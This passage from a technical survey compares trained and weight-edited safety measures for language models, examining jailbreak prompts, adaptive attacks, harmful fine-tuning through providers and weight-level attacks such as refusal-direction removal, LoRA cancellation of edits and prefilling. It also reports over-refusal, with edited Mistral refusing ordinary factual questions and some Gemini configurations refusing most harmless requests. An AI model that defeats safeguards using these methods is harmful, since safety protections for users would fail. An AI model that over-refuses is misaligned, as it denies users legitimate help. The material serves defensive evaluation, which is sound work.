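Abu Shairah and colleagues tested ROSI on four public prompt collections, including WildGuardTest, which separates plainly worded requests from adversarial ones. The table gives attack success rates in percent for four of the nine aligned models, before and after the edit.

| Model | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest, plain | WildGuardTest, adversarial | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
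| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 11.7 | 22.5 → 1.9 | 4.1 → 0.7 | 36.2 → 7.7 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.7 → 6.7 | 12.5 → 1.6 | 8.3 → 1.2 | 37.4 → 26.7 | 93.7 → 61.5 |
| Yi-6B | 52.0 → 15.3 | 20.9 → 7.8 | 9.2 → 0.5 | 39.2 → 22.0 | 89.4 → 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 → 0.0 | 5.9 → 5.3 | 0.7 → 0.0 | 2.7 → 0.0 | 14.8 → 1.8 |

On all nine models, every attack success rate fell or stayed at zero, which is a good result for an edit that needs no training. Every unedited model was most vulnerable to WildJailbreak. ROSI cut the success rate of WildJailbreak prompts by 54 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B (a 60% reduction) and by 13 points on Llama-3.1-8B (an 88% reduction). More than a third of these prompts still worked on the edited Qwen model.

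The two WildGuardTest columns help distinguish resisting jailbreaks from simply refusing more often. On Qwen2.5-3B, ROSI cut the number of successful plain requests by 86% but successful adversarial ones by only 29%. On Yi-6B, the figures were 95% and 44%. On these two models, the edit seems to have worked better against requests that were easy to recognise as harmful than against disguised ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, though, the two reductions were nearly equal.

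All of these prompts existed before the edit. The model answered each one once, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, so sending the same prompt again would produce the same answer. Many hosted services instead choose at random among likely words. An attacker there can gain from repeating a prompt, so the single-try rates may understate the risk.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also claim that ROSI achieves robustness comparable to approaches based on fine-tuning at a much lower cost. Their experiments don't support this claim, because they compare each model only with its own unedited version, not with a model fine-tuned for safety, and include no attacks on the weights. One of the two works cited for the comparison describes how fine-tuning can remove GPT-4's protections. The other describes a trained defence against abliteration, and showing that ROSI matches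 it would require a test that includes attacks on the weights.

### Edited and trained measures on the same prompts

Two comparisons from 2024 did put editing and training side by side. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, built a benchmark called SafeEdit from 540 harmful questions in nine categories and 48 attack templates. They also proposed an editing method, Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM). It looks for the layer where the activations for a safe and an unsafe answer differ most, and then changes one weight matrix in that layer with a few gradient steps on this loss:

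$$L_{\text{DINM}} = -c \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_r),\; p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a single attack prompt, $y^+$ is a safe answer to it, and $c$ sets the balance between the terms. $D$ measures how far the model's predictions on an ordinary request $x_r$ have moved from the original model's. The loss includes the refusal-training loss from the previous section, applied to one example. This makes DINM a hybrid of training and weight editing, although its developers call it knowledge editing and say it needs no extra training.

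They compared it with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers and with DPO. The table shows the percentage of answers that their classifier labeled unsafe when both the question and the attack template were new, and the percentage of trivia questions answered correctly.

| | Llama-2-7B, unsafe | Llama-2-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, unsafe | Mistral-7B, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 52.6 | 55.2 | 54.5 | 51.2 |
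| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.3 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 22.7 | 50.1 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| DINM | 12.6 | 51.6 | 5.5 | 42.9 |

The Llama-2 results are more informative than the Mistral results. DINM and DPO left Llama-2 with similar accuracy on trivia, and DINM's rate of unsafe answers was ten points lower, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points over three runs. On Mistral, both kinds of training nearly destroyed the model's ability to answer trivia questions. Such damage tends to lower an attack success rate, so it doesn't explain DINM's lead, but it suggests that better-tuned training could have done better on both safety and trivia. After editing with DINM, Mistral often refused ordinary factual questions, such as where the International Criminal Court is located.

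A larger problem is that DINM appends a sentence to every query, asking the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the sentence and the edit each contributed on SafeEdit's main test set.

| Unsafe answers (%) | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 78.9 | 51.3 |
| Sentence only | 44.7 | 25.2 |
| Edit only | 47.8 | 39.4 |
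| Both | 22.5 | 6.4 |

The sentence alone did more than the edit alone on both models, by 14 points on Mistral. Unless the trained models receive the same sentence, the comparison is between an edit plus a prompt and training alone. Anyone repeating it should run every model with and without the sentence. If the weights are open, an attacker can leave the sentence out, just as they can leave out a system prompt.

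Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that DINM does better because training steers activations around the harmful parts of a model, whereas their edit partly erases those parts. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this explanation and calls the distinction important. But the original evidence is a probe that found 2.72% less toxicity in the edited region of one model, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the mechanism hypothetical. SafeEdit contains only prompts, so it cannot show whether an erased trait is harder to restore, which would require attacks on the weights.

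The other comparison involves a measure that clearly counts as an edit. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, developed Projection Filter for Subspaces (ProFS), which removes several directions from the weights at once. They subtract the activations for non-toxic sentences from those for matched toxic ones, take out the component that reflects common words, and find the $k$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ that account for most of what remains. The edited weights are

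$$W' = \Big(I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^{\top}\Big) W$$

With $k = 1$, this is ordinary direction removal. On GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, the unmodified model's continuations had an average toxicity score of 48.0%. DPO with 2,000 pairs of sentences lowered the score to 36.4%, and ProFS with 500 pairs lowered it to 26.8%. ProFS reduced general ability slightly more than DPO did. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 32.5 with ProFS and to 29.9 with DPO.

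A tester must look at toxicity and ability together, as one check by Uppaal and colleagues shows. When they skipped the step that protects common words, the toxicity score fell sharply to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

ProFS lowered toxicity more than DPO, but the test didn't include an attacker. The prompts came from a fixed set known to draw toxic continuations, and GPT-2 has no refusal behaviour to bypass. "Robust" in the title refers to mislabelled training data. ProFS gives the same result if the toxic and non-toxic labels are swapped in half the pairs, because a swap only reverses the sign of a difference, and the directions don't depend on the sign. This is useful to developers with mislabelled data, but it isn't evidence that ProFS makes a model resist jailbreaks.

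Both comparisons favour the edited measure. However, they used fixed prompts and models released between 2019 and 2023, and DINM's edit is partly training. The results give some reason to take editing seriously, but they are weak evidence about how well a current edited model would resist someone trying to break it.

### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attacks can overturn results from fixed prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods that keep revising their prompts, including reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with over 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero. One was a trained defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions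 in text that the model processes for someone else. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time with fixed prompts and 96% of the time with an adaptive search.

Representation rerouting, the trained measure from Zou and colleagues, was also among the 12. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against it on 100% of HarmBench requests. The attacker proposes prompts and learns from scores for the target's behaviour. Anyone who repeats the experiment should state whether those scores use only the text or also next-word probabilities, since many services don't reveal those probabilities.

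This 100% and ROSI's 5.3% on HarmBench for Llama-3.1-8B both come from prompt attacks, so the level of access does not explain the difference. However, the attacker adapted to rerouting, while ROSI was tested on a fixed list of prompts, so the figures do not show that editing is the better defence. None of the 12 defences was a weight edit, and Abu Shairah and colleagues ran no adaptive attack. There is some reason to doubt that ROSI would withstand one, since some prompts could weaken or reverse its push towards refusal, though only a test can show whether an attacker would find them.

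Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own evaluation procedure, so they warn against using their figures to rank even the 12 defences they tested. They also checked every successful attack by hand. An attacker that optimises against an automatic judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of the model's weaknesses, and a tester who skips this check may count those errors as failures of the safety measure.

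Adaptive attackers can also change which of two measures looks better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two trained measures on five models that write out their reasoning before answering. Both measures use the same pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean prompt and an adversarial version of it. Output training trains the model to answer the adversarial version as it would have answered the clean one. Activation training trains the model so that its activations just before the answer match those for the clean prompt.

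On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a fixed set of prompt injections succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% of the time against activation training. Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each protected model, allowing about 19,200 tries per model, and gave each trained attacker eight tries at each of 108 new examples. At least one try worked on 57.4% of the examples with output training and on 37.0% with activation training.

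The difference under adaptive attack is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points if the two samples are independent. That margin excludes random variation between attacker training runs, which a tester could estimate only by training several attackers. The 4.4% and 29.6% also come from a different benchmark than the adaptive results, so the change in examples could explain part of the reversal. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when comparing trained and edited measures, because these two shared their training data and their ranking still reversed while the attacker's level of access stayed the same.

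Safety training can also withstand this kind of attacker. In Shah and colleagues' tests on harmful requests, adaptive attackers succeeded nearly every time against the unprotected models but almost never against three of the five models with activation training. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with far more computing power, so the two sets of results need not conflict. A description of an adaptive attack is therefore incomplete without the attacker's computing budget.

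Services that let users write the start of the model's answer, known as prefilling, need a separate test. Shah and colleagues prefilled the protected models' answers with reasoning from the unprotected model that ended in a decision to comply. Models with output training often gave the harmful answer, while models with activation training still tended to refuse. A score from a service without prefilling would not show this difference.

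### Refusals that come from a filter

Many providers of hosted models place a filter in front of the model, usually a separate classifier that blocks suspicious prompts and returns a standard refusal. To someone who can only send prompts, this can look the same as a refusal by the model. The filter is a second confound because testers usually run edited models on their own machines without one, while a trained model on a commercial service may have one.

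Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how much of the refusing a filter does. They ran a text filter in front of two open-weight models that accept both text and images. When the filter blocks a prompt, the model never receives it, so every refusal comes from exactly one of the two. The filter's share is

$$\text{filter's share} = \frac{\text{filter blocks}}{\text{filter blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

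They used 100 prompts for each combination of model and disguise, and the share depended almost entirely on what text reached the filter.

| What the filter received | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

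The case in the last row can't occur in a real service, because a filter that could recover the plain request would already have defeated the disguise. It arises when evaluation code mistakenly gives the filter the benchmark's original wording. The attack success rate was 1% with that error and between 25% and 48% without it.

A filter's refusal rate can overstate how much harm it prevents. The filter blocked 28 to 30% of the disguised requests but lowered the attack success rate by only 9 to 20 percentage points, because many of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. To measure what a filter adds, a tester has to run the same prompts with the filter switched off.

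The effect on a comparison of safety measures is simple to calculate. If the filter blocks a share $g$ of the attack prompts, and the model gives a harmful answer to a share $a$ of the rest, then

$$\text{observed attack success rate} = (1 - g)\,a$$

Suppose a trained model fails on 40% of the prompts that reach it, and the tester attacks it through a service whose filter blocks 30% of prompts. The observed failure rate is 28%. An edited model that fails on 35% of prompts in a local test without a filter then appears worse, although it fails less often than the trained model when neither has a filter.

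Putting the same filter in front of both models restores their order but shrinks the gap between them. If the filter blocks 30% of prompts regardless of whether they would have worked, the attack success rates fall from 40% and 35% to 28% and 24.5%. If it blocks 98%, they fall to 0.8% and 0.7%, and a test with a few hundred prompts would be too small to distinguish the models. To compare the measures, testers should therefore switch the filter off for both models, then repeat the test with it on if they want to assess the finished service.

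A tester who runs the filter can easily separate its blocks from the model's own refusals. The filter's standard message identifies its blocks exactly, and a judge can count the model's refusals among the remaining answers. This is harder on someone else's service. Zhang and colleagues counted empty responses as refusals to capture filtering by the provider, which is sensible for scoring a whole service but would attribute the provider's blocks to the model.

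Over-refusal needs the same treatment. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety score also refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests. If a filter causes refusals like these, weakening the trained or edited measure would not remove their cause.

### What a prompt-only result licenses

A fair prompt-only test supports choosing one safety measure over another for a hosted model, provided that customers can't fine-tune it and the weights stay private. The conclusion holds for attackers who resemble the one in the test and make a similar number of attempts. If none of 300 prompts succeeds, the true success rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts.

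Failures carry over to other levels of access more readily than successes do. Someone who holds the weights can also send prompts, and so can a fine-tuning customer, who may use the model without submitting any training data. For the best attack available at each level,

$$\text{prompt-only rate} \le \text{fine-tuning rate} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{prompt-only rate} \le \text{weight-access rate}$$

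A prompt-only rate of 20% therefore means an attacker with the weights can succeed at least 20% of the time. The rate to use here is the one measured without a provider's filter, because a copy of the weights does not include the filter.

The ranking of the two measures doesn't carry over from prompts to weight access in the same way. In the invented example, the ranking reversed even though each measure failed at least as often under weight access as under prompts.

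## Testing against attackers who can fine-tune through a provider

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can change its weights, which no prompt can do. But the customer makes this change through the provider, who can act before and after the training. Test results at this level of access therefore depend partly on when the provider applies a safety measure, because only a measure applied before the customer's training has to survive it. If a tester applies a trained measure before that training and a weight edit after it, the difference in timing is a further confound.

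### What the customer controls and what the provider keeps

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a process in which the customer chooses a base model, a file of training examples and one of the training methods OpenAI offers. OpenAI runs the training and gives the customer an identifier for using the new model through its service.

Providers can check for harm before and after training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an older page written for GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes both checks. Microsoft screens the customer's data before training and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it simulates a conversation with the tuned model and blocks deployment if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate. Customers can't change the thresholds. They also can't download the weights of models tuned on Microsoft's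 serverless service.

The categories of harm that a provider checks matter when comparing safety measures. Microsoft's checks cover violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 categories, including advice on illicit acts, and blocks a model if too many answers in any category fail. Fraud is outside Microsoft's four listed categories, so passing Microsoft's check is little evidence of how a model will respond to a tester's harmful requests about fraud.

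Both companies tell the customer which categories failed. Honest customers need this information to correct their data, but an attacker can use it to adjust the next attempt. A description of the attack should therefore include how many fine-tuning jobs the attacker may submit, just as a description of a prompt attack should include the number of tries.

Providers also change their checks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset passed OpenAI's check and later failed it with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Testers should record the date of any result from a live service and test both measures in the same period.

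Only the provider can install a new safety measure in its hosted model, so most other testers will have to imitate a service by running an open-weight model on their own machines and letting the attacker control only what a customer could. The imitation leaves out what a provider can do after deployment, which according to Toh and Jain includes monitoring, rate limits, updated safeguards and withdrawal of the model.

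### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations*. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it excluded organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start a new job, although tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The models it still offers for supervised fine-tuning are from the GPT-4.1 family, which is older than GPT-5.

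Other large providers still offer the service. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own models, several of Meta's Llama 3 models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. AWS also offers reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from feedback on its own answers instead of copying sample answers. It has extended this method to open-weight models from OpenAI and Alibaba, according to its *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). Google customers can tune Gemini models and request an automatic evaluation afterwards, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

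Some services give customers much more control. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) explains that users of Tinker, a service for training open-weight models, write their own loss and training loop while the company runs the computation. Crusoe, a cloud company, also lets customers download the tuned weights, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), so a customer who starts with fine-tuning access gains weight access. A tester should record who writes the loss and who keeps the weights, because "fine-tuning access" covers all of these arrangements.

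Many of the models on these services already have public weights. If a provider rejects an attacker's fine-tuning job for one of these models, the attacker can download the model and train it elsewhere. The provider's checks still protect the hosted copy, but they limit what an attacker can do only if the weights are private.

### What a few training examples can do

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes such an experiment on two models. Ten harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in both, and training through OpenAI's service cost $0.20. OpenAI accepts no fewer than ten examples, so a cap on the size of the training file couldn't have prevented the attack.

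The tuned models also accepted kinds of harmful requests that weren't in the training data. Stanford HAI takes this as a sign that the training broadly removed the safeguards and exposed existing behaviour instead of teaching new behaviour. If so, a repair has to restore refusal but doesn't have to remove any new harmful skills.

Toh and Jain, summarising the 2023 experiments, note that harmless training data can also weaken refusal. Screening the data can't prevent this because it contains nothing harmful, but testing the tuned model might detect the weakening. A fair comparison should therefore include a customer with no bad intentions, whose training may weaken one measure more than the other.

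Screening has a more serious limit when the customer is an attacker. Both *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) and Hossain and colleagues report that training data that looks harmless to a provider's filter can still produce a harmful model. Screening is still useful against openly harmful examples. The 2023 experiments don't show how often an attack would get past the checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe.

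### Acting before, during or after the customer's training

Hossain and colleagues sort defences by when they act. Alignment-stage defences strengthen a model before anyone else trains it. Fine-tuning-stage defences change the customer's training, for example by adding safety examples or an extra term to the loss. Post-tuning defences repair the model afterwards, through more safety training or edits to the weights.

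These stages don't depend on whether a safety measure is trained or edited. A developer can apply ROSI before the customer's training, or a provider can apply it afterwards, and the same is true of refusal training. But Hossain and colleagues point out that the second and third stages require central control over fine-tuning, so they are mainly useful to commercial providers. If customers write their own loss function, as they do on Tinker, the provider also can't intervene during training in the obvious way.

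The advantage of acting last is easiest to see with an edit that adds a fixed change $e$ to the weights $\theta_0$. Let $c(\theta)$ be the change that the customer's training makes when it starts from weights $\theta$. The final weights are

$$\text{edit first:}\quad \theta_0 + e + c(\theta_0 + e)$$

$$\text{edit last:}\quad \theta_0 + c(\theta_0) + e$$

The difference between them is $c(\theta_0 + e) - c(\theta_0)$. The order matters because the change made by the customer's training depends on whether the edit is already in place. A model that refuses more has a higher loss on harmful answers, so training on those answers pushes harder against the refusal.

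Suppose that a single number measures a model's tendency to refuse. The number starts at 2, the provider's weight edit adds 3, and an attacker trains the model until the number reaches 0. The final value is 0 if the provider edits before the attacker trains, and 3 if the provider edits afterward. Now suppose that a customer's harmless training always lowers the number by 1. The final value is then 4 in either order. Real refusal isn't a single number, but the example suggests that the order of editing and training will matter most against customers whose training data directly opposes the safety measure.

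After each customer's fine-tuning job, a provider could restore refusals either by editing the weights or by repeating refusal training. Editing has the advantage of taking less compute, because ROSI needs no training steps, whereas repeating refusal training means a second training job for every customer's model. Either repair could damage the skill that the customer paid for, so the tester also has to measure performance on the customer's task.

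The cost of an additive edit can fall further on services that train a low-rank adapter, known as LoRA. Tinker supports this method. Training leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a small addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For an additive edit $E$,

$$(W + BA) + E = (W + E) + BA$$

A provider can therefore train every customer's adapter on the unedited model and then run all the adapters on one edited copy. This gives the same weights as editing each customer's model separately, without a calculation for each customer. It works only if the provider calculates the edit $E$ once, from the original model, instead of recalculating it for each tuned model.

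An edit that removes a direction is different because it multiplies the weights. If $P$ is the matrix that removes the direction, editing last gives $P(W + BA)$, while editing only the original weights gives $PW + BA$. The second keeps whatever the adapter adds along the removed direction. Suppose the removed direction is (1, 0), the edited original weights produce the output (0, 4), and the adapter adds (0.5, 0). The final output is (0.5, 4) if the provider edited first and (0, 4) if it edited last.

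A provider that wants to edit the weights after the customer's last change has to do more than edit the final model once. OpenAI saves usable copies of the model from the last three passes through the training data, so a provider with a similar service would have to edit every copy. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune a model they have already tuned, so the provider would have to repeat the edit after each new job, before deployment.

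### Restoring refusal with an edit

The best evidence for applying an edit last comes from ROSI. Abu Shairah and colleagues applied it to four Dolphin models, whose makers had tuned them to ignore safety. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful instructions that the models answered safely.

| Dolphin model | Before the edit | Edited, direction found with a safety prompt | Edited, direction found without one |
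|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 47.8 |

Abu Shairah and colleagues used a system prompt, the safety prompt, to restore refusal while they extracted the direction, then removed it before testing. With directions found this way, the edited models still followed at least 99.4% of harmless instructions, and no MMLU score fell by more than 0.3 points. When the direction was extracted without the prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe. A provider that recalculates an edit on a customer's model could therefore make the model less safe if the customer's training has suppressed refusal.

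A provider could also save the direction from the original model before the customer trains it. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't test this on the Dolphin models, but they cite studies suggesting that fine-tuning can undo refusal while leaving the circuitry behind it intact. That is some reason to expect a saved direction to work. A tester should try both a saved and a recalculated direction, since they are different safety measures.

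Restoring refusal of plain requests didn't fully restore safety. The edited Llama-3.1-8B Dolphin model had an attack success rate of 47.2% on HarmBench, compared with 5.9% for Meta's unedited chat version under the same judge. The edit helped the Qwen model more, lowering its attack success rate from 52.8% to 20.9%, but the rate for Alibaba's chat version was 12.5%. The Dolphin and official models differ in more than their safety training, so these gaps only roughly indicate how much protection was still missing.

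Given the Llama result, a provider should also test each tuned model before the edit, not only after it. The edited Llama model passes a test with plain requests because the edit hides the effect of the customer's training from that test, but some of the danger remains. A sharp fall in refusals before the edit would be a reason to inspect the customer's job, even if the edited model looks safe.

The Dolphin experiment is indirect evidence about a fine-tuning service because the models' makers weren't trying to defeat ROSI when they removed refusals. An attacker who expects the provider to apply an edit could choose training data with that edit in mind. On the other hand, the makers controlled the whole training process, which customers of most hosted services don't, and the edit still restored a good deal of refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't test refusal training on the same Dolphin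 models, so the results don't show whether it would work better than the edit.

Other researchers have designed edits for the provider to apply after the customer's training. Safe LoRA projects the weight changes from that training, in selected layers, onto a subspace calculated from an aligned and an unaligned copy of the model. Antidote deletes the weights that appear most responsible for harmful answers. A tester can use either as the edited measure when the provider acts last.

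### Whether an edit survives later training

ROSI's results on the Dolphin models don't show how well it would work if the provider applied it before an attacker fine-tuned the model. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't report training any model further after editing it. The benchmark by Hossain and colleagues doesn't test this either, because all five protected models they attacked were produced by training rather than weight editing.

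The form of the edit gives some reason for doubt. Because ROSI's addition to each weight matrix has rank one, even the smallest low-rank adapter on the same matrices could cancel it exactly:

$$W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top} + BA = W \quad \text{if} \quad BA = -\alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top}$$

This shows only that cancellation is possible, not that a customer's training would find it. An attacker also doesn't need to reverse a measure exactly to weaken it, so a trained measure that changes the weights in a more complicated way isn't necessarily safer. In 2023, fine-tuning on the ten examples undid ordinary refusal training.

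There is a stronger case for applying TAR and SEAM before the customer's training, since their developers trained them against later fine-tuning. ROSI's developers did nothing comparable. A trained measure of this kind could plausibly do better before the customer's training, and an edit could do better after it. A test that applies each measure at only one of these points can't detect that pattern.

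### A test with four cells

A fair comparison tests both measures in both positions. The rates below are invented and show how often harmful requests succeed after an attacker's training job.

| | Applied before the customer's training | Applied after the customer's training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained measure | 70% | 30% |
| Edited measure | 80% | 35% |

The trained measure does better in both columns, but someone who compared the trained measure applied before (70%) with the edit applied after (35%) would wrongly conclude that editing halves the risk. That 35-point difference is the 45-point benefit of applying the edit later minus the edit's 10-point disadvantage when both measures are applied before.

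To fill in the cells, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Match the two measures on the original model as before, and fix their strengths before any customer's training.
2. Prepare at least two training jobs, one with harmless data and one with openly harmful data. Use the same data, training method and number of steps in every cell.
3. For the first column, apply each measure and then run the job. For the second, run the job on the original model and then apply each measure.
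4. Put an otherwise unprotected copy of the original model through the same jobs, to show how much each measure adds.
5. Score all the resulting models with the same harmful requests and judge. Also record refusals of harmless requests, general capability and performance on the customer's task.

Step 5 matters especially for the second column, because strengths that matched on the original model may no longer match on a tuned one. If they don't, the tester can repeat the comparison at several strengths chosen in advance.

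Each cell also needs several training runs, because random factors such as the order of the examples affect the result. If the attacker can adapt, they should have the same number of fine-tuning jobs, the same feedback from failed checks and the same knowledge of the measure, including when the provider applies it, in all four cells.

A provider may want to protect the model both before and after the customer's training. The tester can add that combination as a separate condition, but it shouldn't replace testing either measure alone, because the tester can't tell from the combined result which application produced the protection.

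The four cells are easiest to interpret with data screening and deployment checks switched off. Switching them on tests the finished service, in which some jobs never produce a usable model. An average over all jobs can then understate the risk. Suppose an attacker submits ten jobs, the provider blocks six, and the four deployed models answer 5%, 10%, 15% and 50% of harmful requests. Counting each blocked job as zero gives an average of 8%, but the attacker can use the fourth model and get answers to half of their harmful requests.

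## Testing against attackers who hold the weights

Someone with a copy of the weights can edit them directly or fine-tune the model without a provider screening the data or withdrawing the result. Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try direct edits first, because an edit needs no training and little compute. Direct edits also matter when choosing between trained and edited safety measures, because an attacker can use the same arithmetic as a developer who protects a model by editing it.

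### How much of an edit survives

ROSI strengthens a model's push along the refusal direction $\hat{s}$, so an attacker who removes exactly that direction cancels the edit, as shown earlier. How much survives in practice depends on the attacker's estimate, a direction $d$ of length one whose cosine with $\hat{s}$ is $c$. Removing $d$ turns each unit of push along $\hat{s}$ into $\hat{s} - c\,d$, and the part of this that still points along $\hat{s}$ is

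$$\hat{s} \cdot (\hat{s} - c\,d) = 1 - c^2$$

With a cosine of 0.95, about 10% of ROSI's push survives. The push that came from earlier safety training shrinks by the same proportion.

The attacker usually estimates the direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Let $a$ be the length of that difference along $\hat{s}$, and $b$ its length at right angles to $\hat{s}$, which may come from differences in topic or wording. Then

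$$1 - c^2 = \frac{b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1, then 10% of the push survives, or 0.3 units out of 3. If an edit doubles $a$ to 6, only 2.7% survives, or 0.16 units. The edit makes the direction easier to find, so the attacked model refuses less strongly than it would have without the edit. ROSI may not do this to a real model, because it can push harmless requests as hard as harmful ones. Still, the formula suggests that a defender gains more by raising $b$ than by raising $a$.

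If an edit has already deleted the direction of an unwanted trait, deleting it again changes nothing. When multiplying a weight matrix $W$ by $P$ deletes the direction, $P(PW) = PW$. The attacker has to put the trait back, for instance by fine-tuning. Deletion therefore looks more robust than addition against this one attack, provided that the deleted directions carried the whole trait. It doesn't protect refusal, though, because an attacker can still remove the refusal direction from a model whose toxic directions are gone.

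These calculations cover single matrices, whereas a real model has dozens of layers that can weaken or restore a signal. In the closest published test, *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tried several linear edits meant to protect refusal in Llama-3-8B. Once the attacker recalculated the direction on the edited model, direction removal succeeded on 68%, 86% and 92% of harmful requests against three of these edits, compared with 85% against the unedited model. These results fit the algebra, but none of the three edits was ROSI or deleted a trait.

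### Public copies of the original model

The calculations assume that the attacker has only the protected model. If the developer has already published the same model without the measure, the attacker can use that version instead, which defeats trained and edited measures equally.

Developers of both trained and weight-edited measures accept that these offer little protection once a model's unprotected weights are public. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) proposes a weight edit for use before a model's first release, and *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) says that a public clean copy makes its trained defence void. Muhamed and colleagues also assume an attacker who lacks the original model. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in these tests are all public in unprotected form, so adding a measure to one of them now would protect very little. They serve as stand-ins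 for models that nobody has released yet.

An attacker can also use the original model to help break the protected version, which might matter if the protected model is a more capable successor to a public one. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked models protected by representation rerouting, the trained measure from Zou and colleagues. They calculated the refusal direction once from the protected model and once from the original chat model.

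| Model with representation rerouting | Attack success, direction from protected model (%) | Attack success, direction from original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.2 | 48.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 66.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.5 | 27.8 |

On Llama-3-8B, rerouting seems to have kept the attacker from finding the refusal direction with a fresh estimate, without removing the model's dependence on that direction. On the other two models, the attacker did better with a fresh estimate than with the direction from the original model. A tester who assumes that the attacker has the original model should therefore try both directions on both the trained and the edited measure.

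### Attacking measures that resist fine-tuning

A measure can resist one attack on the weights and fail against another. Kuo and colleagues showed this with TAR and SEAM, two measures trained to withstand harmful fine-tuning. They attacked each one with direction removal and with prefilling, using a fixed, unoptimised opening for the prefill. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful requests.

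| Requests | Measure | No attack | Prefilling | Direction removal | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Untouched | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Untouched | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Untouched | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

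For direction removal, they counted a request as answered if any of many versions of the attack worked on it.

SEAM had the lowest rates before any attack, but direction removal raised them almost to the level of the untouched model. SEAM is designed so that each training step towards harmful answers damages the model's other abilities, and direction removal avoids this damage because it involves no training. After one version of the attack, the SEAM model's MMLU score had fallen only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the attacker still had a model with nearly all of its ability.

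TAR held up much better in this test, although its low general ability may partly explain this. Its HarmBench result is also uncertain. Kuo and colleagues separately analyzed what they describe as the same full search and reported a rate of 77% instead of 33%. The two figures for AdvBench are closer, at 68% and 62%.

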